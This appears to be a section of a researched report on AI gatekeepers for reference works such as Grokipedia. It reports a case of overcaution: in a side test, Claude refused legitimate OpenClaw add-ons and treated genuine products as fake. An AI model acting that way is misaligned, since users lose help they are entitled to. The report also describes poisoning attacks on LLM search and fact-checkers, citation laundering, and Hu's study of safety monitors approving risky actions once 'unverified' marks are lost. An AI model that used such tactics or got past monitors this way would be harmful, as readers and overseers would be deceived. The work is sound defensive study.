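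The result also depends on how likely the claim was to be right before the gatekeeper looked at any sources. If half of all submissions are right, as OpenAlex found, a single page that multiplies the odds by 10 raises the chance to 91%. A gatekeeper therefore gains most from checking that sources are independent when the claim is surprising, or when the submitter could freely choose what to falsify and where.

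In the citation-chain attack, the review and the forum post openly cite the first page, so a careful reader would count the three as little more than one source. The attack still had the highest average success. Its pages differ from the apparent-consensus pages in other ways, so the citations may not explain the whole difference in success.

### Telling the model to be suspicious

Chen and colleagues tested a defence prompt on three of the more vulnerable models. The prompt included a ranking of sources by reliability, along with instructions to treat everything from the web as possibly hostile and to require two or three independent sources before accepting a claim.

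| Model | All attacks | Apparent consensus | Authority plus citation chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% → 24.6% | 72.7% → 54.5% | 65.9% → 68.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 20.1% → 12.9% | 34.1% → 13.6% | 61.4% → 45.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 17.4% → 6.1% | 29.5% → 6.8% | 45.5% → 25.0% |

The prompt helped every model overall, but it did not help Gemini 3 Flash resist citation chains. Requiring two or three independent sources is a weak defence against someone who has planted three, unless the model can tell that they are not independent.

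The software around the model also affected the results. The researchers ran the same three models inside OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant with its own standing instructions and tools. The success rate fell for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiniMax-M2.7, but with Gemini 3 Flash, forged authorities succeeded 59.1% of the time, up from 27.3%. The researchers did not establish which part of OpenClaw was responsible. An operator would need to test the exact combination of model, instructions and software it plans to use.

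A side test showed that a suspicious model can reject genuine products as well as invented ones. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini to recommend add-ons for OpenClaw in ten high-stakes situations, such as payroll. With genuine search results, Claude gave no useful answer in any of the ten, and in eight it treated OpenClaw or its add-ons as fake or unsafe. GPT-5.4 mini gave sensible answers in all ten. When three planted pages promoted an invented add-on, Claude refused every time, while GPT-5.4 mini accepted it every time and gave the command to install it. In a wider test with 18 situations across three assistants, Claude accepted no invented add-ons, GPT-5.4 mini accepted 17, and the newer GPT-5.5 accepted 16.

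Claude's refusals of legitimate software may be specific to OpenClaw, since Claude rejected none of the genuine products in 11 further checks on a different assistant and on ordinary developer tools. But a test that counted only successful attacks would have missed these refusals and given Claude a perfect score. A gatekeeper that behaved this way would keep out forgeries but also reject true entries about anything it did not recognise.

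GPT-5.4 mini's results fit the idea that it relies on prior knowledge. It resisted almost every attack in familiar markets but accepted nearly every invented add-on for software so recent that its training data probably contained little about it. A gatekeeper model would have similarly little to draw on if a forger targeted an obscure entry.

### Attacks on automated fact-checkers

Automated fact-checkers take a claim, gather evidence and return a verdict with reasons, which is closer to a gatekeeper's job than recommending products is. *Fact2Fiction* (He, Li and colleagues, August 2025) attacked two of them, DEFAME and InFact, which both break a claim into smaller questions, look for evidence on each and combine the answers.

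This gives some protection against crude forgeries. For example, Sean Connery never wrote a letter refusing to appear in an Apple commercial. A planted passage in which his friends confirm that he did does not answer the smaller question of who first published the letter, and a search on that question finds genuine evidence that the story came from a satirical website.

Fact2Fiction gets around this by copying the fact-checker's method. The attacker first submits the claim and reads the reasons for the verdict. A language model then guesses the smaller questions and writes false passages that answer each one, with most of the passages addressing the points that seem to decide the verdict. The evidence collections averaged about 823 genuine passages per claim. Adding about eight false passages (1%), each at most 30 words long, reversed the verdict on 42% of the claims that DEFAME had judged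 correctly and 46% of those that InFact had. Adding about 66 (8%) raised those rates to 64% and 60%. The rates include both false claims that the systems came to support and true claims that they came to reject, so they don't measure false acceptance alone.

The published reasons helped the attacker most when the attacker could add only a few passages. At the 1% level, the success rate against InFact fell from 46% to 34% when the attacker spread the passages evenly over the questions instead of following the reasons. At the 8% level, the difference was only three percentage points. An attacker could use the reasons that Grokipedia publishes in the same way.

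He and colleagues conclude that current defences do not work against their attack, but one filter helped considerably. It discards passages that resemble each other too closely, and it cut the attack's success rate from 42% to 26% against DEFAME and from 46% to 27% against InFact. Rewording the claim before checking it helped much less. Most of these runs used GPT-4o mini, a small model from July 2024, so the exact rates may be a poor guide to current systems.

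A later paper, *DECEIVE-AFC* (February 2026), leaves the evidence alone and rewords the claim, without changing its meaning, so that a fact-checker with web search misjudges it. Earlier attacks of this kind did not work well against systems that search the web. The approach suits a submitter, who both writes the claim and chooses the evidence.

In November, Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026) had a language model write fluent false evidence, including invented reports and audits, for *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*. They planted it in the training data of a small classifier that judges claims, and the classifier's accuracy score fell by up to 47%. Since the damage came through training, the figure does not apply to a language model that reads a forged page while making a decision. Their results on defences are more relevant. An existing filter whose designers had reported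 94% accuracy against cruder forgeries caught only 27% to 38% of the fluent ones.

Qazi and colleagues built a filter that caught 70% to 86%. It takes 20 passages and discards the 10 that least resemble the others in meaning and vocabulary. This method relies on most of the evidence being genuine. If a submitter has written two of the three pages about a furniture maker, the genuine page will probably resemble the others least, and a filter of this type would tend to discard it. The filter that helped against Fact2Fiction relies on nearly the opposite assumption, that passages that agree too closely are forged. Which assumption is right depends on who wrote most of the pages, and the gatekeeper doesn't have that information.

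### From search results to submissions

These experiments placed false material in search results, collections of evidence or conversations. None tested whether a gatekeeper would publish a change to a reference work submitted with invented sources, so their success rates cannot be used to estimate how often a gatekeeper would accept a false claim.

A submitter has some advantages over the attackers in these tests. SearchGEO's planted pages had to reach the top of the results and then compete with at least seven others, whereas a submitter gives the gatekeeper the links directly and may face no competing page. But a gatekeeper can leave the entry as it is, while a model that has to recommend something will look for a product to name. The gatekeeper's policy may also warn against self-published sources, and Grok first objected to Savage's blog post on that ground.

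The differences between models, and their vulnerability to pages that only look independent, are more likely to carry over than the rates. Newer models may not fix the problem. Gemini 3.5 Flash did better than Gemini 3 Flash overall (25.8% against 31.4%) but worse against citation chains (75.0% against 65.9%). GPT-5.5 was barely better than GPT-5.4 mini at resisting invented add-ons. GPT-6 Luna, among the newest models tested, was still fooled by one in seven invented textbooks.

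Researchers could test this directly without much difficulty. They could copy part of a database offline, so that nothing false went live, and choose entries whose correct values they had confirmed independently. They could then submit true changes with genuine sources and false changes supported by books that don't exist, single invented pages, or several invented pages that agree, and count how many true changes the gatekeeper rejected and how many false ones it accepted. Some of the people submitting false changes should be able to read the reasons for a rejection and try again. The sample would need to be large, because a gatekeeper that rejected all of 300 forged submissions could still have a true false-acceptance rate of about 1%.

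## How do false claims acquire real citations?

A fabricated page often leaves traces, such as a website registered last month or a historical society that nobody can find. These traces are absent when a false date has been laundered through a genuine newspaper by a reporter who believed it, because the only fault is in the reporter's source for the date.

Suppose someone edits an online encyclopedia to give 1987 as a furniture company's founding year and cites nothing. A few months later, a reporter writing about the company copies the year without mentioning the encyclopedia. Another reader then notices that the date has no source, finds the newspaper article and cites it. The two publications now seem to confirm each other, although the only basis for either is the original edit. This is called circular reporting. When it happens through Wikipedia, it is also called "citogenesis", a word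 that the cartoonist Randall Munroe introduced in his webcomic xkcd in November 2011.

Nobody after the first editor needs to be dishonest. The reader who added the newspaper article did what most reference works ask of contributors.

### The Casio F-91W

In 2009 somebody added a wrong release year, 1991, to Wikipedia's article on the Casio F-91W, a digital watch released in 1989. A 2011 BBC article repeated the wrong year. That made the error hard to remove, because Wikipedia's editors usually treat the BBC as a reliable secondary source. People who contacted primary sources were repeatedly told 1989, but a private reply counts for less on Wikipedia than a published article. The error lasted until 2019, when the television station KSNV described the case as an example of citogenesis. Editors then restored 1989 and cited KSNV.

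The true date therefore could not replace the false one until a news story covered the error. Savage had the same difficulty with Grokipedia. A gatekeeper that always prefers a news article to a letter from the manufacturer would have accepted the false date, 1991, and rejected the true one, 1989.

### Why opening the link does not help

A gatekeeper that opened the BBC article would have found a real news page containing the year 1991. The citation would have passed the checks that catch nonexistent books and invented websites.

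Searching for more sources can make a false claim look better supported. In 2008 a student wrote in Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, that the animal was also called the "Brazilian aardvark". The Independent, The Daily Telegraph and other British newspapers later used the name, as did books from the universities of Chicago and Cambridge. The name would have passed a rule requiring two independent sources several times over, although copies of a single claim make it hardly any more likely to be true.

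Finding a laundered claim's first appearance exposes it. In 2007 an editor wrote on Wikipedia that people in parts of northern Canada call a group of rabbits a "fluffle". The sentence disappeared in 2010 and came back in 2015 with a source dated 2011. Anyone who checked only the 2015 version would have seen a claim supported by an older source. In 2023 the linguist Ben Zimmer traced the word to the 2007 edit. By then writers had been using it in books for years, so "fluffle" has arguably become a real word through repetition, though repeating a false claim about the year a watch went on sale would not make it true.

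A source can raise suspicion simply because it was published after the claim it supports. In 2014 an anonymous editor added to the comedian Dave Gorman's article that he had taken a career break to hitchhike around the Pacific Rim. When others questioned the claim, the evidence offered was an article in The Northern Echo, a regional newspaper, published after the edit. Gorman denied the story on his television show in 2016.

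A program could apply part of this method. The database would record when each value first appeared in an entry, and the gatekeeper would flag any source published later. A newspaper notice from 1995 cannot have copied a 2026 edit, but an article published three months after the edit may have. For the later article, the gatekeeper would look for another basis for the claimed date, such as an interview with the founder. This would delay some good corrections, because honest reporters also write about companies that an encyclopedia already covers.

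It also works only if the gatekeeper can see where the claim started. A false date planted in Wikipedia may later be submitted to a business directory with a newspaper article as its source, and the directory's own history would show nothing odd. Grokipedia's log now shows some old approvals as rejections, so an investigator relying on it could also be wrong about when a claim went in.

### Laundering on purpose

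The same process can start from a forgery. In 2001, SISMI, then Italy's military intelligence agency, released forged documents that appeared to show that Iraq had tried to buy uranium powder from Niger. Other countries' intelligence agencies referred to the documents when they tried to convince governments and the public that Iraq had bought the uranium. A US intelligence official later called this "the same bad information coming in different doors". An analyst who checked only that each agency had really made its statement would not have discovered the forgery.

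A submitter with a false founding date can do the same on a smaller scale by sending a press release with the wrong year to a local newspaper, which costs almost nothing. If the newspaper prints the year without attributing it to the press release, the submitter has, without forging a page, a real citation from an outlet with an editorial staff.

### How a claim loses the label "unverified"

Laundering a false claim depends on hiding the reason to doubt it. The reporter could see that the date had no source, but the newspaper's readers could not. Language models similarly leave out doubts when they pass summaries to one another, as Hu (2026) showed in *Silence Is Endorsement* with models acting as safety monitors. These monitors decide whether another AI agent may carry out an action, often from a summary instead of the original evidence.

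Hu wrote 16 harmless actions and 40 risky ones that would be fine with proper authorization, such as giving a contractor temporary access to a company's data dashboard. Each monitor judged every action under four conditions, in which the accompanying note contained no claim about authorization, another agent's claim of authorization marked "UNVERIFIED", a plain statement that the action was authorized, or an authorization marked as verified. The table shows how often six of the eleven monitors approved the risky actions.

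| Monitor | No claim | Marked unverified | Mark removed | Marked verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3% | 5.2% | 60.1% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.1% | 8.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5% | 6.0% | 98.5% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0% | 48.0% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.0% | 99.4% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 91.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The warning affected the decisions of the first four monitors. Without it, they treated a bare assertion almost exactly like a verified one. The warning didn't affect the last two. Even an assertion marked as unverified raised Qwen2.5-3B's approval rate from 4% to 99%.

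Hu then checked whether models drop such warnings without anyone attacking them. Across 60 summaries, models dropped the warning entirely 10% to 13% of the time. Models that compressed notes for storage in an agent's memory lost it more often, with rates across 250 notes ranging from 36% for Mistral-7B to 90% for Llama-3.1-8B. Two other models rated these outputs by meaning, so a paraphrase that kept the doubt did not count as a loss.

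In a full chain, one model summarized the request, a second compressed the summary and a third decided whether to approve it. With the warning intact, three monitors approved at most 5% of the risky actions but also rejected 47% to 100% of the harmless ones. When the chain lost the warning, they approved 57% to 81% of the risky actions and rejected none of the harmless ones. The warning had made the monitors more cautious about every request but did little to help them tell risky requests from harmless ones.

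When Hu replaced the summarizer, the first model in the chain, with a better one, the wording of the warning survived 98% of the time instead of 59%, but the monitors still approved 43% to 48% of the risky actions. Telling monitors to reject unverified authorization worked for some, while others stayed vulnerable or began refusing legitimate requests. Hu recommends storing the claim's status in a separate field that software attaches to the claim and keeps with it through the whole chain.

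These were permissions, not facts about companies, and most of the models were small. But a gatekeeper has the same weak point if one model summarizes web pages and another decides based on the summaries. "The owner's website gives 1987, with no other evidence" can easily become "founded in 1987". A gatekeeper whose deciding model reads the pages itself avoids this handoff, but the doubt may still be lost at publication, because a database field for the founding year usually has no room for a caveat.

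### AI systems that cite Grokipedia

AI systems can now take over the reporter's role. Ahrefs, a company that sells search data, found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia across AI systems by March 2026, compared with about 25 million of Wikipedia. That is far fewer, but still a lot for a site that was then less than five months old and whose edits no person checks.

Citogenesis originally depended on a journalist happening to write about the subject, and an editor might have caught the error. A chatbot can repeat a false date as soon as somebody asks. If a blogger copies the answer without its link, the next gatekeeper to search for the date finds what looks like an independent source.

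In Savage's case, if a chatbot had repeated the invented accusation and a website had printed it, Grok would have had an apparently independent source for it, while Savage at first had no source for his correction. The Ahrefs figures measure reuse but don't track individual errors through this loop, so how often it happens is unknown.

### Citations for sale

Laundering is easiest to measure in scientific publishing, where databases record which paper cites which. Academics also have a strong motive for it, because universities use citation counts in hiring and promotion.

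In *Google Scholar is manipulatable*, Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested how easily someone could inflate citation counts on Google Scholar, Google's free search engine for academic work. They first surveyed professors at ten leading universities. Most of those who replied considered citation counts when judging candidates, and over 60% of that group got the counts mainly from Google Scholar. Only 574 of more than 30,000 people replied, so these percentages are rough.

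The researchers then invented a scientist with an interest in fake news and a fictional university for him to work at. ChatGPT wrote 20 papers for him, which cited only one another, and the team uploaded them to three preprint servers. Two servers accepted the papers after a two-day review, and the third accepted them immediately. Google Scholar credited the invented scientist with 380 citations and ranked him 36th in the field of fake news. It also listed nonexistent papers because some of the 20 had cited them.

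One server deleted the account and its papers two weeks later, but the citations stayed on Google Scholar. Someone can therefore post a document containing a planted citation, wait for the index to count it, and then remove the document. Of the papers citing five real researchers with suspicious records, 32% were no longer on the servers that had hosted them.

Finally, the team bought 50 citations from a company that advertised a "booster" service. They cost $300 and appeared within 33 to 40 days, according to cef-cfr.ca. All 50 came from five papers, four of them in one special issue of a journal that mostly publishes chemistry. These papers also contained blocks of references to other people, who were probably customers too. The trade has since become more organized. *Citation manipulation is on the rise*, from the scholarly publishers' association ALPSP, describes companies that sell packages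 of 10, 25 or 50 guaranteed citations.

Google Scholar did not question the invented scientist's profile. In *Google Scholar is (still) doing nothing about citation manipulation*, published in May, Richardson (2025) found no sign that it had acted against such schemes in general. It does sometimes remove individual cases. RNZ (2025) reported that it removed Larry, a cat with 12 papers and nearly 150 citations, after a week. But Larry's creators wanted to make a public point, while a paying customer would try to avoid attention.

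Clarivate calculates journals' impact factors from citations. Retraction Watch's *Citation issues cost these 20 journals their impact factors this year* (2025) reports that Clarivate withheld impact factors from 20 journals for excessive self-citation or for citation stacking, in which journals inflate one another's citation counts. Clarivate also stopped counting citations to retracted papers, a change that affected 1% of journals.

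### References that appear in no paper

Besançon, Cabanac and colleagues (2023), in *Sneaked references*, found citations that existed only in a paper's metadata, unlike bought citations, which appear in a document that readers can open. When a publisher registers an article's DOI, it usually sends a list of the article's references to Crossref, the main registration agency. Crossref passes the list on to other databases without checking it against the article, so a publisher can add references that don't appear in the article.

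The first clue was an article that had 107 citations and only 62 downloads less than two months after it came out. The papers that supposedly cited it didn't mention it. Besançon and colleagues followed the citations to three journals of one Indian publisher, Technoscience Academy, and compared the number of references on each article's web page with the number at Crossref. The difference between the two gives a rough minimum for the references that somebody added:

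extra references = references at Crossref − references in the published article

One article listed seven references, but Crossref held 47 for it, 40 of which had been added. Dimensions, a downstream database, showed 13 references for the same article. All 13 were among the added ones, and the seven real references were missing.

Of 3,506 articles, 230 had more references registered at Crossref than appeared in the article itself. The extra references numbered 5,978, or 9% of the 65,836 registered. Some came from carelessness, as when one article's list of 27 references was registered four times, but carelessness does not explain why two researchers gained about 3,100 and 1,560 citations. Retraction Watch reported in *How thousands of invisible citations sneak into papers* (2023) that it was unclear who had altered the data and that the publisher did not reply to its questions. The records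 have apparently been corrected since, though ASBMB Today notes that this may have come too late.

In a second, far larger case, Besançon, Cabanac and colleagues (2025) found 80,205 such references in the data of a single journal, the *International Journal of Innovative Science and Research Technology*, all citing that same journal. According to Times Higher Education's *Open-access journal sanctioned over metadata ‘manipulations’* (2025), one paper gained 6,059 citations this way. The journal blamed an employee's mistake.

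Crossref suspended the journal's right to register new records and later began to revoke its membership. Crossref's *Finding sneaked references in the scholarly literature* reported no evidence of a large-scale problem. The same researchers found more than a million papers with at least five more references in their data than in their bibliographies. Many of these may be duplicates or processing errors, so both statements can be right.

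OpenAlex also uses Crossref's data. A gatekeeper that looked up a paper's citation count in OpenAlex could have no reason to open the articles listed as citing it and find the references missing.

### Papers that exist only as references

Language models have added another route, because they sometimes invent references and authors publish them without checking. Such a reference starts as a fabricated source and becomes a laundered one when later papers copy it, giving it a citation record of its own.

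In December 2025, Ben Williamson, an education researcher at the University of Edinburgh and a journal editor, received a manuscript that cited an article he had never written, "Education governance and datafication". *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* (Williamson, 2026) describes how he searched for the title and found a second version, with a co-author and in a different journal, which did not exist either.

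*Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* (Tay, 2025) reports that the phantom article had 43 citations on Google Scholar by then. When Google Scholar cannot match a reference to any document, it may create an entry from the reference alone. This is useful for old books that are not online, but it gives invented articles the same kind of entry. People then find the entry and cite it, which raises its citation count. When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT whether the article was real, it answered yes and pointed to a web page that was actually another paper citing the phantom. A more capable paid version sometimes found a post by the supposed authors exposing the article as fake, but its answers varied with the wording of the question.

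Phantom references existed before chatbots. *The phantom reference strikes again* (2019) discusses one that the publisher Elsevier made up to show authors how to format their reference lists. Authors and editors overlooked it so often that it received nearly 400 citations.

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers to estimate how many were invented by language models. They searched for each title in an index built from OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, then searched Google Scholar for those they hadn't found. Some references had always failed to match because of typing errors or obscure sources, so the researchers took the failure rate before ChatGPT as normal and counted only the later increase as invented. By August 2025 the increase ranged from 0.21% of references on the biology preprint server bioRxiv to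 1.91% on SSRN, which holds mostly social science. They estimate that the four collections they studied had 146,932 invented references in 2025.

Of the invented references in a set of bioRxiv preprints, 85.3% were still in the papers when journals published them after review.

The count may be too low for the phantom references that matter most here, those that many papers cite. Zhao and colleagues accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it. Without that rule, they would have counted many genuine but obscure works as invented. But the rule could also let a phantom with 43 citations pass as a real article, and the method becomes less likely to catch a phantom as more papers cite it.

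A second audit, published in The Lancet in May 2026, found far fewer invented references. Its leader, Maxim Topaz, a nursing and data science researcher at Columbia University, explained it in an interview with 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*. His team used software and human reviewers to screen about 2.5 million biomedical papers in the archive PubMed Central. They found about 4 invented references per 10,000 papers in 2023 and 56.9 in early 2026. Zhao and colleagues' rate for the same archive was 0.27% of references. The papers they sampled had about 51 references each, so their rate equals roughly 1,400 invented references per 10,000 papers, about 24 times the Topaz team's early 2026 figure.

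Differences in method explain at least part of this gap. Topaz's team looked for individual references it could identify as fabricated, and must have missed some. Zhao and colleagues attributed the whole rise in unmatched references to language models, but some of it could have other causes. The true level is quite uncertain, though both audits found a steep increase. Topaz found that 98.4% of the affected papers had been neither corrected nor retracted, and he says other papers still cite them.

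Smaller studies that checked references by hand had similar results. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 papers with invented references at three leading conferences on language technology in 2024 and 2025, with half of the papers from the most recent conference. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) counted 17 invented references in the 2026 proceedings of a computing education conference, up from 3 the year before. One reference in that study combined a real title and venue with authors who had nothing to do with the paper, so a gatekeeper that looked up only the title would have accepted it.

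Whether an invented article gets an entry depends on the index. Tay notes that OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar appear to show only references that match a work they already hold, so an invented article gets no entry there. But if their matching is too loose, they may credit the reference to a real paper with a similar title. For a gatekeeper, an entry on Google Scholar is weak evidence that a work exists, and a DOI that leads to the full text is much stronger evidence.

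### What a count of references is worth

A citation count is informative as long as few people have a reason to inflate it. If a database accepted an entry for any researcher with ten citations, an entry would cost about $60 at the price Ibrahim and colleagues paid. A higher threshold would raise the price in proportion, but it would also shut out honest researchers in small fields who can't or won't buy citations. A rule that a founding date needs two newspaper articles has the same weakness, since anyone who can get two reporters to copy a date from an encyclopedia can meet it.

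Citations are still useful if the gatekeeper examines the works they come from. Ibrahim and colleagues compared five suspicious researchers with others of similar age, field and citation count. They counted each researcher's citations in the year when these peaked, first in Google Scholar and then in Scopus, a database whose journals an independent board selects. The suspicious researchers had 96% fewer citations in Scopus, and the others had 43% fewer. Of 50 papers that cited the suspicious researchers heavily, 18 included none of these references in the main text. Besançon and colleagues also examined citing works by comparing their registered references with the published ones, which a program can do.

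Bought citations tend to arrive in bulk, so Ibrahim and colleagues also proposed a measure of concentration, the c²-index, which is the largest number n for which n papers each cite the researcher at least n times. The five suspicious researchers scored from 23 to 45. Famous scientists can also score highly, because others often cite many of their papers together, so Ibrahim and colleagues multiplied the index by the share of the person's citations that come from those n papers. No Nobel laureate scored above 2 on this adjusted index, while four scientists involved in public scandals all scored above 5.

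The adjusted index is better at catching researchers who buy many citations than those who buy few. A researcher with 500 ordinary citations, each from a different paper, might buy 50 more from five papers that cite him ten times each. His c²-index would be 5, and the five papers would supply 9% of his citations, so his adjusted score would be only about 0.45. A gatekeeper with a fixed threshold makes this worse, because someone just short of the threshold needs to buy only a few citations.

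To check a newspaper article cited for a founding date, the gatekeeper needs to ask where the newspaper got the year. An article that quotes the founder or describes a document from 1987 adds evidence. If the article only mentions the year in passing, the gatekeeper should treat the year as possibly copied, even if the newspaper is a good one.

A gatekeeper that finds suspicious citations should ignore them and judge the submission on the rest, without assuming that whoever benefits from them arranged them. Retraction Watch's *A citation alert led researchers to a network of fake articles* describes fake preprints that seem designed to raise certain researchers' citation counts. The researchers who gained most deny any involvement and say they reported the articles themselves. If a gatekeeper punished whoever benefited, anyone with $300 to spend on citations could get a rival's entry rejected.

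## Can a gatekeeper judge a source by its domain?

Finding out where a newspaper got a founding year can take more time than the entry justifies. Judging the page's reliability by its domain is much faster, because a program can look up a site's rating almost instantly and one rating covers every page on the site.

Domain reputation also works fairly well on ordinary pages, since a newspaper that checks facts and prints corrections will get more dates right than an anonymous blog. It works less well on submissions because the submitter chooses the page. Suppose a newspaper has printed 10,000 founding dates and got 99% of them right. A date picked at random has a 1% chance of being wrong, but a dishonest submitter can search for one of the 100 errors, or try to get a new one printed.

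A gatekeeper can take its ratings of sources from a list that people maintain. Without one, a language model relies on preferences among publishers that it learned in training.

### Wikipedia's list of perennial sources

Editors of the English Wikipedia started their list of source ratings in 2018, mainly to avoid repeating arguments about the same outlets. A rating begins with a discussion on a public noticeboard, where editors examine factors such as a source's record of fact-checking and corrections. Big disputes go to a formal request for comment, and an editor sums up the consensus. A 2024 discussion of the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, involved 120 editors and lasted two months.

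Wikipedia's *Reliable sources/Perennial sources* rates sources from "generally reliable" through "no consensus" and "generally unreliable" to "deprecated", and some sites are also on a spam blacklist. The page tells editors to go back to the discussions when in doubt, because the summaries and discussions contain guidance that the rating leaves out.

Much of that guidance concerns which subjects a source is reliable on. Editors consider the New York Post marginal on entertainment and generally unreliable on everything else. They accept the Anti-Defamation League's database as evidence that a hate symbol exists, but not for the symbol's history. Ratings can also depend on when an article was published. Editors rate the technology site CNET generally reliable up to October 2020, when a new owner took over, and generally unreliable from November 2022, when it began publishing error-filled articles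 written by AI. A gatekeeper that stored one rating per domain would get many of these cases wrong.

Deprecation on Wikipedia is weaker than a ban. According to Wikipedia's deprecated sources page, when an unregistered user or an account less than seven days old adds a link to a deprecated source, a bot typically removes it. More established editors see a warning, which they can dismiss. Only the blacklist stops an editor from saving a link. Old citations can stay until somebody reviews them, and editors may still cite a deprecated source for its own views.

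Wikipedia's list of deprecated sources includes Crunchbase, a database of companies, because users supply much of its data. A submitter could add a false founding date to Crunchbase and then cite it. The list also includes the Daily Mail, a British tabloid that editors deprecated in 2017 for poor fact-checking and fabrication. However, dailymail.com once belonged to the unrelated Charleston Daily Mail in West Virginia, and some Wikipedia articles still cite that paper at that address. A program that rejected every dailymail.com link would also reject those citations.

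McGrady (2025), in *With Grokipedia, Top-Down Control of Knowledge Is New Again*, defends the list but agrees with its critics that it has encouraged editors to classify sources that need some nuance. He thinks this cuts short arguments they should have case by case. An unattended gatekeeper given only the ratings would make this worse, because nobody would be there to argue for an exception.

### Do models rate outlets as experts do?

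Early tests asked models how reliable an outlet was. *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs* (2025) reports that Yang and Menczer found a moderate correlation of 0.54 between ChatGPT's ratings and those of human experts, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation. The outlets they tested included satirical and non-English ones.

*The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025) compared three models with NewsGuard, a company whose staff rate news sites. The models recognised 85% to 97% of the sites that NewsGuard considered unreliable. They also agreed with more than 90% of the clearest ratings, high or low, from a second service, Media Bias/Fact Check. However, they tended to overrate or underrate an outlet depending on its political orientation.

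Some evidence suggests that these preferences help when a model chooses its own sources. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) studied a model that wrote Community Notes, the short corrections that users attach to posts on X. The model's sources had the highest credibility ratings more often than those of human writers, who relied more on social media. But the study used Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings of whole domains, so it can't show whether the particular pages were right. The model's second most cited website, after Reuters, was Wikipedia, where a gatekeeper could run into circular reporting.

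An operator can't learn how a gatekeeper will decide just by asking the model to rate sources. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) compared 13 models' credibility ratings of sources with their choices when sources disagreed. In 38 of 195 comparisons, a model significantly favoured one kind of source in its ratings and the other kind in its choices.

### Changing only the label

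To isolate the effect of a source's name, Schuster and colleagues wrote 7,440 pairs of conflicting statements about fictional people, buildings, companies and so on. For instance, two tables might give different headquarters for the same company. The models chose between the two versions first without any sources, then with invented sources attached. The measure was the change in probability:

source preference = P(version A with sources) − P(version A without sources)

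If a model gives version A a probability of 50% without labels, and 70% when a government office appears to support A and a social media user appears to support B, its preference for the government office is 20 percentage points. Overall, the models preferred governments, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. All the models tended to prefer newspapers with a higher circulation.

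Nothing in the tables settled which version was correct, but most of the models usually picked one even when they had the option of saying that the question had no answer. Repeating a claim from a low-ranked source could also reverse the ranking. The models were open-weight models from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may decline to pick a version more often.

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on real news. For each of 3,855 events, a model chose between three articles, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names without changing the articles, the choices shifted noticeably towards the articles that now carried the favoured names. Telling the models not to favour any source did little to reduce this preference and sometimes strengthened it.

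Some of the preferences were sensible. When models recommended research papers, they chose those labelled with the New England Journal of Medicine 96% of the time in health, but only 19% of the time in computer vision. So a model can take the subject into account, as Wikipedia's editors do. Other preferences made little sense. Models treated an outlet described as "K years old" differently from one "established in year Y", even when the two meant the same thing.

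The most recent test used newer models and real web searches. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, had 12 models search for products, hotels and scholarly works. Every model favoured some websites and avoided others, even when the items met the same requirements and appeared at the same position. For pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other, the researchers then counted the cases where the model selected exactly one of the two.

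| Source of the worse item | Source of the better item | Model selected the worse item (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | Avoided | 68% |
| Neutral | Neutral | 19% |
| Avoided | Preferred | 2% |

These figures could partly reflect other differences between the websites' items. So in a separate test, Song and colleagues kept each item's title and text fixed and swapped the websites. The preferred website's name raised an item's selection rate in all 12 models, by 9 to 21 percentage points for scholarly works and 19 to 65 points for products.

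Training seems to be one cause. The researchers trained three small models on pairs of products labelled with invented shops. When one shop's label was on the better product in 80% of the pairs, the models learned that pattern and applied it where it no longer held, choosing that shop 70% to 75% of the time between equally good products.

Models relied more on the source when information was missing. When a request specified a price and the listing gave none, some models reasoned that a favoured shop usually had low prices. Adding the same suitable price to both products weakened the preference in all five models tested, though by only 3 points in one. Telling the models that the website had no relation to the price made almost no difference.

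A gatekeeper faces the same problem with many founding dates, because a page rarely explains where its date came from. None of these experiments involved accepting or rejecting a submission, so the size of the effect may differ. But they suggest that moving a false date to a better-known website could greatly improve a submitter's chances, even without any new evidence.

### Which sources does Grokipedia use?

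*What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) compares the sources cited by Grokipedia and Wikipedia. The researchers downloaded nearly all of Grokipedia in the days after its launch and matched its citations, and those in the corresponding Wikipedia articles, against Wikipedia's list of perennial sources. Triedman worked part-time as a contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise, which is linked to Wikipedia, but did the study independently.

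| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to "generally reliable" sources | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to "generally unreliable" sources | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Citations to blacklisted sources | 0.04% | 0.1% |
| Articles citing at least one blacklisted source | 0.6% | 5.5% |

In a preview of the results in Indicator, Mantzarlis reported that 2.6 million of Grokipedia's citations, or 6.0%, went to sites that Wikipedia's editors rate poorly, including deprecated sources. Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy website InfoWars 34 times, while Wikipedia cited neither.

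The 76 citations of Stormfront and InfoWars make up only about two in every million on Grokipedia, but they show that no rule kept such sites out. The larger shift towards poorly rated sources matters more for accuracy. Measuring it with Wikipedia's own list favours Wikipedia, whose editors try to follow that list, so Triedman and Mantzarlis repeated the comparison with scores that other researchers had compiled from several expert ratings. Sites with the lowest scores received only 0.03% of citations on Grokipedia, but that was three times their share on Wikipedia.

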